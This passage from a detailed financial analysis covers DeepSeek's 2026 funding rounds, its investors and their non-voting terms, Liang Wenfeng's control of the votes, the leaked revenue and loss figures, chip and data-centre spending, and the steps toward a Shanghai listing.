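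The final terms were different. The Information reported on 15 June that the round had closed at more than 50 billion yuan. The next day, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) named Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the top outside backers. State money came from an AI fund instead of the semiconductor fund. Alibaba is not among the reported investors. 金融界 puts the total at about 51 billion yuan and gives most of the individual sums.

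| Investor | Reported sum, billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20 |
| Tencent | about 10 |
| CATL | about 5 |
| NetEase | about 3 |
| JD.com | about 3 |
| IDG Capital | about 3 |
| Monolith | about 3 |
| Others, including Loyal Valley Capital, Shixiang Capital and the state AI fund | about 4 (the remainder) |

Outsiders supplied about 31 billion yuan ($4.6 billion), well below the $7.4 billion reported in headlines. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that they invested even though most of them got no vote.

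The reported valuation also varies by source. 金融界 puts it at nearly 400 billion yuan after the investment, or about $59 billion. The Information's figure of "more than $50 billion" is consistent with that but much less precise. The yuan figures suggest that the round sold about 13 per cent of the company, and the dollar figures almost 15 per cent.

### What Liang told investors in May

Liang spoke to investors online for four hours during the first round. The meeting was most likely in May, because he said the last model had been released in late April and the next would likely follow in late June. A recording or transcript later leaked, and the Chinese transcript carries a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. It is probably mostly genuine, because people familiar with the second round told Bloomberg that online reports of his comments to investors had frustrated Liang.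 But the text is full of what look like speech-recognition errors, so individual words and figures are less reliable than the general argument.

Liang told the investors that he had not started DeepSeek to make as much money as possible or to list it. The goal was AGI, and he described the route as a staircase. Language models came first, followed by models that reason step by step and then by agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The next step was continual learning. After two months at a company, a new employee who is asked to "fetch Wang" knows who Wang is, but a model has to be given all such background. Liang thought a model able to learn on the job could help build its successor, and that robots should come last because by then AI could do most of the work of developing them.

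Liang repeatedly spoke of "restraint", which he meant mainly as a commercial strategy. He argued that a company that wants 5 per cent of the world's income will lose to one that wants 1 per cent, which will lose to one that wants 0.1 per cent, until somebody asks for too little to survive. DeepSeek therefore set prices for its API, which gives other companies' software paid access to its models, to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months. Liang thought the company could double those prices and nearly double its revenue. When DeepSeek cut one model's price to a quarter of its previous level, staff cheered in the company chat.

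Liang compared immediate revenue to sesame seeds in the same talk. When an investor asked how he would balance research against the demands of public shareholders, he answered "we want it all", according to the English version, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. He expected a few hundred million dollars of revenue from business customers in 2026, and said that in the worst case selling API access could support a listed company.

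Liang was much less relaxed about computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. Liang believed that the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token, while China's largest used tens of billions. Training a model as large as the American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting research. That would cost more than the entire 50 billion yuan.

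He wanted to spend the new money on chips as fast as possible and said that spending it all within six months would be ideal. He didn't expect to manage that, because chips were hard to find at a reasonable price. He thought DeepSeek's purchasing department would be doing very well if it spent 20 billion yuan in 2026.

Liang's remarks about staff were the part of the talk most relevant to the decision to raise money. He called the stability of the team DeepSeek's biggest "core interest", perhaps its only one, and said that losing people was its greatest risk. He said the financing had largely removed that risk because employees now held options worth substantial sums. Liang had a reason to reassure people who were about to invest, and he also claimed that fewer people left DeepSeek than its competitors. Even so, he named the same benefit that the insider had described in April, which makes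 staff options the best-supported reason for seeking outside money at all.

### How much did Mythos matter?

*Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek* (2026), published by The Information on 26 June, instead attributes Liang's change of heart to Mythos, a model that the American developer Anthropic previewed in April and described as powerful enough to find and exploit flaws in software. The article cites three people familiar with Liang's thinking. As The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026) summarizes it, Liang concluded that matching such models would take far more money for data and computing power.

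The account fits the dates, but someone who had just decided that DeepSeek needed a huge sum to catch up with Mythos is unlikely to have set out to raise only $300 million. The account better explains how that plan grew into a round of 51 billion yuan within two months.

The investor meeting offers some support for this reading. One investor asked about catching up with the "Office" level and the "MIS" level in coding, and Liang replied that the first was a fairly certain goal and the second only a goal. The two terms are almost certainly garbled versions of Opus and Mythos, both Anthropic models, since another investor later mentioned "MILOS" alongside "O4.7". The Low Down explains "MIS" as the name of DeepSeek's own training framework, but that is hard to reconcile with its use for a level of ability that DeepSeek had yet to reach. Liang added that the gap with a larger, unreleased model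 was still considerable, and that a DeepSeek model big enough to narrow it might begin training at the end of 2026 if all went well.

So he was probably thinking about Mythos in May. He was less clear that money would close the gap. He said that preparing good training data was expensive and that half of his core researchers were doing it. When an investor asked whether the financing would speed this up, he answered that the real limit was time. Chips were scarce for everybody in China. More money would help DeepSeek buy what was available, at a premium if necessary, but would not guarantee that it could buy enough.

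The cost of computing power would have been a problem even without Mythos. High-Flyer earned an estimated 8 billion yuan in 2025, and even at that rate it would need more than six years to earn what the first round raised. An AI entrepreneur told Liu in April that Liang couldn't subsidize DeepSeek from the hedge fund indefinitely. Liang could still afford a great deal, as his 20 billion yuan shows, but not a laboratory on the American scale.

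DeepSeek meant to spend some of the money on hiring. Its drive to at least double every department began on 25 June, ten days after news of the first round's close. It posted the openings on several social-media platforms, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026). In the announcement, DeepSeek wrote, "Humanity is on the eve of AGI." In *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*, Liu (2026) counts 33 kinds of position in Beijing and Hangzhou, including one for people of extraordinary ability from any professional background. Eight were in software development and algorithms, some of them for a team that builds coding agents and measures its work against Anthropic's Claude Code.

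Liang had told investors that DeepSeek had almost no formal structure and that he was already having to create some because parts of the work could no longer move forward without it. Doubling the staff would make the need for structure more urgent, in finance as much as in other areas.

### The second round, July to November

DeepSeek was talking to new investors by mid-July, about a month after the first round closed. Bloomberg reported that it wanted at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan ($71 billion). The Information reported a target of 50 billion yuan and linked it to fast-growing revenue. The two reports are compatible because Bloomberg's allowed for a total several times its minimum.

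Then the transcript of the May meeting spread across the Chinese internet. The moderator had asked investors not to pass on sensitive details, especially the number of chips. On 25 July Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek had verbally told some prospective investors that the signing they expected in the coming days would not go ahead. Their sources attributed this partly to Liang's frustration over the leak. They did not give the other reasons, and said the deal might resume.

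The fundraising resumed in less than two weeks, at a valuation no lower than before. On 5 August, according to 金融界, the business magazine *Caijing* reported that DeepSeek was again seeking about 50 billion yuan, now at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, and hoped to sign by the end of the month. By 27 August the prospective investors included Shixi Capital, a semiconductor specialist that planned to put in about 5 billion yuan, including about 1.5 billion from the chip designer GigaDevice.

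DeepSeek missed its August target because it was still choosing among investors. On 23 September 投资界 reported that DeepSeek had recently dropped some of them, including ones whose money came from state bodies, unlisted companies or private individuals. The report gives no reason. Perhaps DeepSeek, as a company preparing to list, wanted to be able to identify everyone behind its shareholders.

The round did not raise several times its target, as one person involved had expected, but the total did double:

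- On 8 October, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) put the expected amount at 80 billion yuan or more.
- On 22 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepSeek had completed a $15 billion round, nearly twice its first target, as relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).
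- At the end of October, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gave a figure of nearly $16 billion.

Describing the round as "completed" may have been a few days early. *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (Global Times, 2026), also published on 22 October, relayed a Chinese newspaper's report that the parties could finalize the round in the coming days. *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) confirms that DeepSeek increased its fundraising target twice.

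The best figures come from Yicai Global, which reported on 20 November, citing registration records, that a new partnership for the second-round investors held 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. It put the post-money valuation at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). The records don't show how much money came in. Earlier reports gave a final total of about 105.5 billion yuan. That is $15.7 billion at Yicai's exchange rate, which explains why some outlets wrote $15 billion and others $16 billion. These were still the latest figures in early December.

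Tencent and three funds backed by CATL were again the largest contributors, with about 9.6 per cent of the partnership each, or roughly 10 billion yuan. China Mobile and an entity under CITIC Securities, the brokerage preparing DeepSeek's listing, each supplied about 8 billion yuan.

Subtracting the new money from the final valuation leaves about 510 billion yuan, almost exactly what DeepSeek had asked for in August. Investors' enthusiasm therefore doubled the size of the round but barely changed the price. The existing owners gave up about 17 per cent of the company, compared with about 9 per cent if DeepSeek had sold 50 billion yuan of shares at the August price.

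It isn't obvious why DeepSeek wanted so much. In May, Liang doubted that he could spend even 20 billion yuan by the end of the year, and said that a company with cash coming in didn't need to keep much money in its account. He may have found more uses for it since then. Global Times lists model training, computing power and recruitment as the purposes of the round, and DeepSeek was reportedly building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek may also have wanted to raise money while investors were keen, and to gain powerful shareholders before a listing. The steady price fits this second explanation, since a company that only wanted cash could have tried to sell fewer shares at a higher price.

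Yan had no reported part in most of the fundraising. DeepSeek closed its first round three months before he arrived, and by then it had also begun, paused and restarted the second and set the price. He arrived between 14 and 23 September, so he may have joined while investors were being removed. The increases from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 105.5 billion became public after he had reportedly started work, as did the closing. A new CFO would normally help decide how much to accept and from whom, but Yan's role in those decisions has not been reported. Some of the larger total may reflect commitments that investors made before he arrived.

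## Who controls DeepSeek, and what did its investors accept?

After two funding rounds, Liang owns about two-thirds of DeepSeek but controls more than 99 per cent of its votes. Outside investors put in about 136 billion yuan ($20 billion), and all except one state fund accepted non-voting shares.

### The first round's terms

Most investors in the June round invested in DeepSeek through Hangzhou Chengli, a limited partnership created in May that bought the shares. The investors are entitled to their part of any profit, but the managing partner, a small company called Hangzhou Chengce, decides how to vote. Liang owns 99 per cent of Hangzhou Chengce and someone named Tao Sha owns the rest, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026).

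In return for giving up votes, the investors got priority access to DeepSeek's financial information and priority in buying shares in later rounds. They also accepted a five-year lock-up. The exception was the state AI fund, which bought its shares directly and kept its votes, according to The Decoder. 金融界 adds that no lock-up applies to the fund.

A venture fund typically has about ten years to invest its clients' money and return it, so five years without being able to sell is a long time. It isn't clear when the five years began. If they run from the June closing, Hangzhou Chengli's investors cannot sell until mid-2031, even if DeepSeek lists in 2027.

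Investors may also have agreed not to recruit DeepSeek's employees or encourage them to start competing companies. GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) relays a report that Liang told them in May that this was a condition of investing. The report comes from an outlet affiliated with the Chinese technology publisher 36Kr, and nobody has verified it, but it is plausible given how much Liang worried about losing people.

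Such a pledge would have bound Tencent, the largest outside investor, which had already hired Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first large model. It would not have bound ByteDance or Xiaomi, which are not among the reported investors and hired two of the best-known researchers who left DeepSeek.

### Ownership and votes

Company registrations show who holds DeepSeek's shares. 金融界 published the holdings after the first round, and 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！* (2026) lists those registered on 17 November, after the second round.

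| Shareholder | After first round, % | After second round, % | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 60.19 | 49.70 | Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng in person | 31.01 | 25.60 | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (second-round investors) | none | 17.27 | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengli (first-round investors) | 8.52 | 7.04 | Liang |
| State AI fund | 0.28 | 0.39 | The fund |

Press reports put Liang's share after the first round at either 81.65 or 84.29 per cent and describe both figures as "control", but neither measures his votes. The best figure for his votes comes from DeepSeek's statement about its own ownership in the listing papers of Unitree, a robot maker whose shares DeepSeek bought in the listing. According to the statement, as quoted by 金融界, Liang held 31.0078 per cent directly and controlled another 68.7129 per cent through Ningbo Cheng'en and Hangzhou Chengli,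 for a total of 99.7207 per cent. Only the state fund's shares were outside his control.

The 81.65 per cent is his economic ownership, meaning the part of DeepSeek's value that belongs to him. He controls all of Ningbo Cheng'en's votes but owns only part of the partnership. The figure works if he owns about 84.13 per cent of it:

31.01 + (0.8413 × 60.19) = 81.65

The reports on the funding don't identify the owners of the other 16 per cent of Ningbo Cheng'en. Companies often use such partnerships to hold shares for employees, so these owners may be staff.

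DoNews published the 84.29 per cent figure without a calculation, and it does not match the register after the round. It was most likely copied from an older register in which Ningbo Cheng'en held 99 per cent of the company and Liang 1 per cent, because 1 + (0.8413 × 99) is 84.29. DoNews reports that Ningbo Cheng'en held 66 per cent and Liang 34 per cent just before the round, which would put Liang's economic ownership at about 89.5 per cent.

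If DeepSeek had paid its shareholders 1 billion yuan in July, about 816 million would have gone to Liang, 96 million to the other owners of Ningbo Cheng'en, 85 million to the investors in Hangzhou Chengli and 3 million to the state fund. If the shareholders had voted on the payment, Liang would have cast 99.72 per cent of the votes.

He would have won that vote even if the investors had held ordinary shares. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for the biggest decisions, such as issuing new capital or changing the company's articles, and Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en together held 91.2 per cent. The partnership therefore mainly kept eight investors from becoming shareholders with individual legal rights. It also left Liang a lot of room to sell more shares later.

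### The valuation implied by the register

The state fund paid about 0.98 billion yuan for 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of about 350 billion yuan for the whole company. The other outside investors paid about 30 billion yuan for 8.52 per cent, which implies about 352 billion. Sacra, a private-company research firm, derives a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan ($51.8 billion) from a July filing.

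Press reports put the post-money valuation higher. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites one source for about 400 billion yuan. At that valuation, the state fund would have had to pay about 1.1 billion yuan and the other outsiders about 34 billion. The reported payments would all have to be too low by the same proportion, so about 351 billion is the better estimate. The higher figure may come from treating 351 billion as the pre-money valuation and adding the 51 billion yuan raised, which gives 402 billion.

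What happened to Liang's own 20 billion yuan is less clear, but he doesn't seem to have put it into Hangzhou Chengli. Cailianshe reported in July that Tencent held just over a third of that partnership, which is what 10 billion yuan would buy if outsiders supplied all of the 30 billion. If Liang's money had been included, Tencent would have held a fifth.

Liang does not appear to have received new shares either. His direct holding fell from 34 to 31.01 per cent and Ningbo Cheng'en's from 66 to 60.19, exactly as the outsiders' purchases would cause. He may have invested through Ningbo Cheng'en, or paid more into the company for shares he already held, but the register alone is not enough to tell.

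The new shareholders therefore received 8.8 per cent of DeepSeek. Dividing the full amount raised by the reported valuations gives 13 to 15 per cent, but that treats Liang's money as if it had bought new shares too.

A source told Jiang that leading the round would keep Liang in charge of the company. His investment limited dilution, but he didn't need it to keep control. If outsiders had supplied the entire 51 billion yuan at the same price, they would have owned about 14.5 per cent of the company and still had no votes.

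### What changed in the second round

The second round used the same structure. The new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, dates from 21 August, and Hangzhou Chengce also manages it. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, confirms that the investors again have no votes. When the 31 investors joined, Hangzhou Chengce's share of the partnership's capital fell from 83.33 per cent to 0.0001 per cent, and Liang left the list of direct partners. Neither change weakened his control, because a managing partner's power doesn't depend on how much it contributed.

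Liang's economic ownership fell much further than his share of the votes. According to an article on 凤凰网, it was about 67.42 per cent after the round, which again fits a stake of about 84 per cent in Ningbo Cheng'en. He controls every registered holding except the state fund's, which gives him about 99.61 per cent of the votes.

State-owned investors supplied 27 per cent of the round, according to media reports relayed by Yicai. That is about 28 billion yuan, and nearly all of it came without voting rights. The state AI fund again bought shares directly, bringing its holding to only 0.39 per cent. *STAR Market Daily* reported on 凤凰网 that at least one other state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure.

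Investors had little influence over the terms, according to the same article. Some asked for better conditions through their fund managers, but a person familiar with the deal said they were generally told there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek also gave participants relatively little information about itself. It checked the names of the funds' investors and rejected one investor that several fund managers had hoped to bring in.

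Investors had different reasons for accepting this. Most of the industrial companies cared more about working with DeepSeek than about the return on their shares, and some of the internet platforms planned to do business with it afterwards. Others wanted to support Chinese AI models. Investors who mainly wanted a profit were more cautious, and once they had added taxes and fees to the price, some decided to wait.

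First-round investors had priority for the new shares, and most of them invested again. Of those named in the earlier reports, only JD.com is not listed by name in the new partnership, though it could have invested through someone else's fund.

The lock-up may have become shorter. In its September article, 金融界 cited a *Caijing* report that DeepSeek was adapting the deal to STAR Market listing requirements and might require second-round investors to hold their shares for three years. First-round investors were negotiating changes to their own terms. If those terms stay the same and each lock-up runs from the closing of its round, second-round investors could sell in late 2029, while first-round investors would have to wait until mid-2031. No later report confirms the final terms for either group.

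The register also points to a slightly lower valuation for this round than the 615.5 billion yuan in most reports. Tencent's reported 10 billion yuan bought 9.5653 per cent of Hangzhou Chengyan, so the partnership as a whole invested about 104.5 billion. It received 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek, which implies a post-money valuation of about 605.5 billion yuan ($89 billion).

The lower figure is probably right because, without the new money, it matches the pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan that *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* (Zhang, 2026) reported in August. The lower figure also means that DeepSeek's share price rose by about 42 per cent between the rounds. If the first round valued the company at 400 billion yuan, as the press reported, the increase would be only 25 per cent.

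### What is left for the CFO to decide

Yan arrived after Liang had set up the second-round partnership, which keeps the votes with Liang as founder. Yan will have more to do on the next sale of shares. Liang has about 24 per cent of DeepSeek's votes through his control of the two investor partnerships, but only while they hold their shares. When the lock-ups end and the partnerships sell, the buyers will normally get the votes. A shorter lock-up would please investors but allow those sales to happen sooner.

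Without those partnerships, Liang would have 75.3 per cent of the votes today. DeepSeek could then issue new shares equal to about 11.5 per cent of the enlarged company, raising about 78 billion yuan at the second round's price, before he fell below two-thirds. He would keep a simple majority after a far larger sale. Yan can therefore recommend a large listing without endangering Liang's control, at least if Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en keep their shares.

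Yan's authority over spending depends on what Liang delegates. A CFO can ordinarily set budgets, choose where to keep the cash and delay a purchase that lacks approval. But if Liang wants to buy more chips or cut the price of a model, no group of shareholders can overrule him. Liang also has the votes to replace DeepSeek's legal representative, the person whose signature binds a Chinese company. DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万* names Pei Tian as the holder of that post.

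The investors' information rights give Yan some responsibility to people other than Liang. His department has to produce figures the investors can rely on, and if it doesn't, they may complain or decline to invest again. But they cannot dismiss Yan or stop Liang from dismissing him.

Yan has more independence over the accounts. Liang cannot use his votes to make an auditor accept improperly recorded revenue, and a listing requires signed financial statements. If Liang wanted to file before Yan thought the accounts were ready, Yan could not appeal to the other shareholders, but he could refuse to sign.

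## What do the reported accounts and spending plans show?

In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek's revenue was tiny for a company with its valuation, though it was growing very fast, and its losses were also small. DeepSeek spent large sums on computers, but very little of that spending had yet been counted in its losses, so the leaked accounts are a poor guide to what it will earn or lose in 2027.

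### The leaked accounts for January to July

DeepSeek does not publish accounts. On 25 August The Information, citing two people with knowledge of the company's financial data, reported that DeepSeek's revenue from January to July was about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* relays the report's other figures, including a net loss of about 715 million yuan for the seven months, compared with 935 million for all of 2025.

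The closest thing to an official document is a July stock-exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker with a small indirect stake in DeepSeek. According to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), the filing gave the size of the first funding round and the resulting valuation. The revenue and loss figures come from the two unnamed people, who spoke while DeepSeek was negotiating its second round. Nobody has reported whether an auditor checked the figures.

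At first sight the loss seems to have narrowed, but this compares seven months with twelve. The monthly averages rose.

| Million yuan | 2025, total | 2025, per month | January–July 2026, total | January–July 2026, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 48 | 4 | 475 | 68 |
| Net loss | 935 | 78 | 715 | 102 |
| Implied costs | about 983 | 82 | 1,190 | 170 |

The costs in the last row are revenue plus the net loss, a calculation that ignores tax and items such as interest and subsidies. Monthly revenue rose by about 64 million yuan and monthly costs by 88 million, so the average monthly loss grew by almost a third. But DeepSeek became much less dependent on its owner's money relative to its size, losing about 1.5 yuan for every yuan of revenue in 2026, compared with nearly 20 in 2025.

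It isn't clear whether the loss includes the cost of employees' share options. Accounting rules treat options as an expense even though the company pays no cash for them, and DeepSeek's rising share price could make that expense large.

### Two very different margins

DeepSeek's gross margin was 82.9 per cent on paid API access to its models but 44.6 per cent overall. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service.

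The free chatbot probably explains the gap. Nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from the API, and the chatbot has no charges or advertising, according to 张's summary of a later report by The Information, *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*. If the API brought in the whole 475 million yuan, serving its customers cost about 81 million. But at an overall margin of 44.6 per cent, DeepSeek's total direct costs were about 263 million. The other 182 million yuan, or 26 million a month, would then be mostly the cost of answering free users' questions. That would be roughly 0.2 yuan (3 US cents) a month for each of the app's 129 million or so monthly users.

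The API margin is high for a company known for low prices, but it fits Liang's aim of recovering the cost of equipment in about ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, or sixty months, its cost is a sixth of the revenue, which leaves a margin of 83 per cent. This calculation ignores electricity, so its close match with the leaked figure is partly luck, but it makes that figure easier to believe.

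张 notes that 82.9 per cent is higher than the margins of OpenAI and Anthropic, but this comparison favours DeepSeek. The Standard gives 39 per cent for OpenAI in the first quarter and an expected 63 per cent for Anthropic in 2026. Both appear to be company-wide figures, so it is fairer to compare them with DeepSeek's 44.6 per cent, which is slightly above OpenAI's margin and well below Anthropic's.

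### Revenue since the summer

Later reports give only *annualised revenue*, or run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In mid-July, The Information, citing three people, reported that DeepSeek's was between $400 million and $500 million.

A rate of $400 million a year, or about $33 million a month, is hard to reconcile with the accounts. If DeepSeek earned that much in June and no less in July, those two months would account for about $67 million of the $70.7 million it earned in the first seven months of the year. That would leave only about $4 million for January to May, though Sacra estimates that DeepSeek was already earning about $1 million a month at the end of 2025. The July rate was therefore probably based on a few strong weeks or days. It may also have included prepayments, because API customers pay in advance and the money doesn't count as revenue until they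 use the models.

On 24 September, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reported that annualized revenue had more than doubled to $1 billion. At that rate, DeepSeek would take in about 567 million yuan a month, more than it did in the first seven months of 2026 combined. Liang gave investors the figure at a confidential meeting when he was selling them shares, so he had a reason to base it on a flattering period.

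Part of the increase came from higher prices. DeepSeek raised its API prices in August, to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their old level according to Sacra, and Liang told the investors that customers had not left. But some probably cut their use or moved to cheaper models. Sacra puts the run rate at $500 million in August. If that was before the price rise, the same purchases at the new prices would have raised it to at least $1.15 billion.

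By early December, no newer revenue figure had appeared, nor had any profit or loss figure for a period after July. Usage kept growing. Sacra reports that DeepSeek's models processed 10.5 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter in late July, and by late November a single DeepSeek model was processing 100 trillion. Revenue has probably grown more slowly than usage, because much of that usage went through one of DeepSeek's cheapest models and other companies can host its open-weight models without paying it.

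### Revenue against the valuation

The ratio of DeepSeek's valuation to its revenue depends mostly on which revenue figure one uses. DeepSeek was seeking a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan ($74 billion). That is 614 times its annualized revenue of about 814 million yuan, based on the 475 million yuan it earned in seven months. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Revenue Nears $500 Million as Chinese AI Startup Eyes IPO* gives a ratio of about 148 because it uses the July run rate. The September run rate gives a ratio of 74.

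The ratio of roughly 600 leaves out the company's fast growth, and the ratio of 74 is based on its best recent weeks continuing all year. An investor who signed in October would have given more weight to the September figure, but would also have bought in at the higher valuation that included the new money, which was about $89 billion, or 89 times the September rate.

This is still very expensive. DoNews gives valuations of about $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic in mid-2026. Multiplying the quarterly revenues in The Standard by four puts OpenAI's valuation at about 37 times its annualised revenue and Anthropic's at about 21 times. DeepSeek's revenue wasn't exceptional in China either. Zhipu reported an annualised $1.8 billion, and MiniMax went from $150 million in February to $800 million in August, according to 张.

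Investors in DeepSeek were therefore paying for revenue it had yet to earn. But Liang told them in September that increasing revenue was not a priority. DeepSeek was using more than 70 per cent of its computing power to train new models and less than 30 per cent to serve users.

### Computers, chips and the site at Ulanqab

DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure in the same seven months, according to 钛媒体. That is about 23 times its revenue. The article doesn't give a source for the figure, so it is less reliable than the revenue and loss figures. It is plausible, though, because Liang said most of DeepSeek's chips had arrived only that spring.

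钛媒体 reports that the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from 15 million to about 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. At that price, 11 billion yuan would buy about 580 servers with 4,600 chips in total, less than a tenth of the 50,000 chips that Liang thought a model on the American scale would need.

The next big expense is a data centre in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. 凤凰网 puts the total investment at tens of billions of yuan. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) explains that companies build there because land and electricity are cheaper and the cool climate reduces cooling costs.

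People familiar with the plan say DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). 凤凰网, crediting Bloomberg, reports that most would run models for users rather than train them. The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026) reports that the timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

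DoNews values the order at about $2.56 billion (17.4 billion yuan). This is exactly $16,000 a chip for 160,000 chips, so it looks like an estimate based on a price per chip, not the total on a contract. It also seems to leave out the buildings, power supply and cooling. One gigawatt shared among 160,000 chips is about 6 kilowatts each, several times what an AI chip normally needs even with its share of the cooling, so DeepSeek would probably have room for many more chips and would need to pay for them.

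DeepSeek is also developing its own chips, though no outlet has reported a budget for them. Much of the cost of designing a chip is engineers' pay and test production, and a company spends that money years before the chip can replace any that it buys.

### Why the loss was so small

A company can spend 11 billion yuan in seven months yet report a loss of only 715 million because accountants treat equipment differently from salaries. When DeepSeek buys a server for 19 million yuan, its cash falls by that amount at once. But because it now owns the server, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the machine. The cost counted each year, called *depreciation*, would be 3.8 million yuan for this server over five years.

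If the whole 11 billion yuan went on equipment with a five-year life (an assumption, since DeepSeek's accounting policy isn't public), depreciation would be 2.2 billion a year, or about 183 million a month. All of DeepSeek's costs from January to July averaged only 170 million a month, so most of the equipment cannot have been in use for most of that time. Some of the money may have been deposits on chips that had not arrived. Either way, at least 9.8 billion of the 11 billion yuan had not yet been counted in the loss, provided that the spending and loss figures cover the same companies.

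The rough estimate below shows how this could affect a full year if revenue continues at September's pace and other costs stay at their January–July level.

| Item | Billion yuan a year |
|---|---|
| Revenue at the September rate | 6.8 |
| Direct cost of the API, at 17.1 per cent of revenue | −1.2 |
| All other costs, including the free chatbot | −1.9 |
| Depreciation on the 11 billion already spent | −2.2 |
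| **Profit** | **1.5** |

DeepSeek may therefore have been making money by the autumn, despite its growing losses earlier in the year. The estimate probably overstates depreciation slightly, because the other costs already include some of it, and understates wages, because DeepSeek planned to at least double its staff. The 160,000 Huawei chips would add about 3.5 billion yuan of depreciation a year at DoNews's price. Without extra revenue from those chips, the profit would become a loss of about 2 billion yuan.

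### Decisions for a finance chief

Operating losses are a minor problem for Yan, and the pace of infrastructure spending matters far more than any saving on office costs. DeepSeek raised about 156 billion yuan in 2026, which would last more than seven years if infrastructure spending and losses continued at their January–July pace. But an analyst quoted by Global Times expects spending on computing power to increase, perhaps several times over, as models grow. If DeepSeek's infrastructure spending quadrupled, the money would last about two years.

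DeepSeek has good reasons to buy quickly, because Nvidia servers have become more expensive and Huawei's customers may have to wait. But a company that buys at five times the foreign price can lose heavily if chips become easier to get, since it would have to reduce the value of its servers in the accounts and record the loss all at once. If the equipment is useful for only three years instead of five, depreciation on the 11 billion rises from 2.2 billion to almost 3.7 billion yuan a year, enough to wipe out the profit in the estimate above. A finance chief can stagger the orders or tie payments to delivery, so that DeepSeek doesn't finish a building at Ulanqab a year before Huawei can fill it.

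How much cash DeepSeek should keep depends on how long investors will keep funding AI companies. 钛媒体, citing foreign media, reports that DeepSeek doubled its second round from about 50 billion yuan because of the price of Nvidia chips and to build a reserve in case the AI bubble bursts. The rise in server prices would justify an increase to about 63 billion, so the other 42 billion or so must be for the reserve or for larger plans. A reserve of that size dilutes the existing owners, but the worry behind it is reasonable because Zhipu and MiniMax lost much of their market value after early investors became free to sell their shares in the summer.

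Liang was still talking about restraint on pricing in May, but DeepSeek raised prices in August. The increase suggests that DeepSeek can charge more when it has too little computing power to serve everyone. It could raise prices again or move some chips from training to the API, but moving chips would slow the research that Liang cares about most. Competition from other companies that host the same models also limits how much DeepSeek can charge.

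Finally, DeepSeek has to decide how much computing power to own. Rent counts as an expense as soon as the company uses the machines, so renting would make the loss look worse at first, but DeepSeek could stop renting when demand fell. Owning should be cheaper for machines that run day and night for years. DeepSeek could also own what it needs for training and rent extra capacity for busy periods. Liang told investors in September that DeepSeek's smaller models ran smoothly on graphics chips made for video games and could handle most everyday tasks. If that works for paying customers, DeepSeek may need fewer expensive chips to serve them than the Ulanqab plan allows for, which would be a reason to order the 160,000 in stages.

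## What must happen before DeepSeek can list in Shanghai?

Before it can sell shares to the public, DeepSeek has to become a joint-stock company, spend at least three months in tutoring, obtain audited accounts and satisfy both the stock exchange and the national securities regulator. In early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had finished even the first step. A listing in early 2027, which *The Wall Street Journal* described in October as possible, is therefore very unlikely. Between May and the autumn of 2027 is a better guess.

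### Becoming a joint-stock company

DeepSeek is a limited company, the usual form for a private Chinese business, and a limited company can't offer shares to the public. Its shareholders must first vote to turn it into a joint-stock company, whose capital is divided into equal shares. The change needs two-thirds of the votes, so Liang can pass it alone. According to an article on 凤凰网, DeepSeek's operating company still had the Chinese words for "limited company" in its name when it updated its entry in the company register on 24 November, so it had not yet converted by then.

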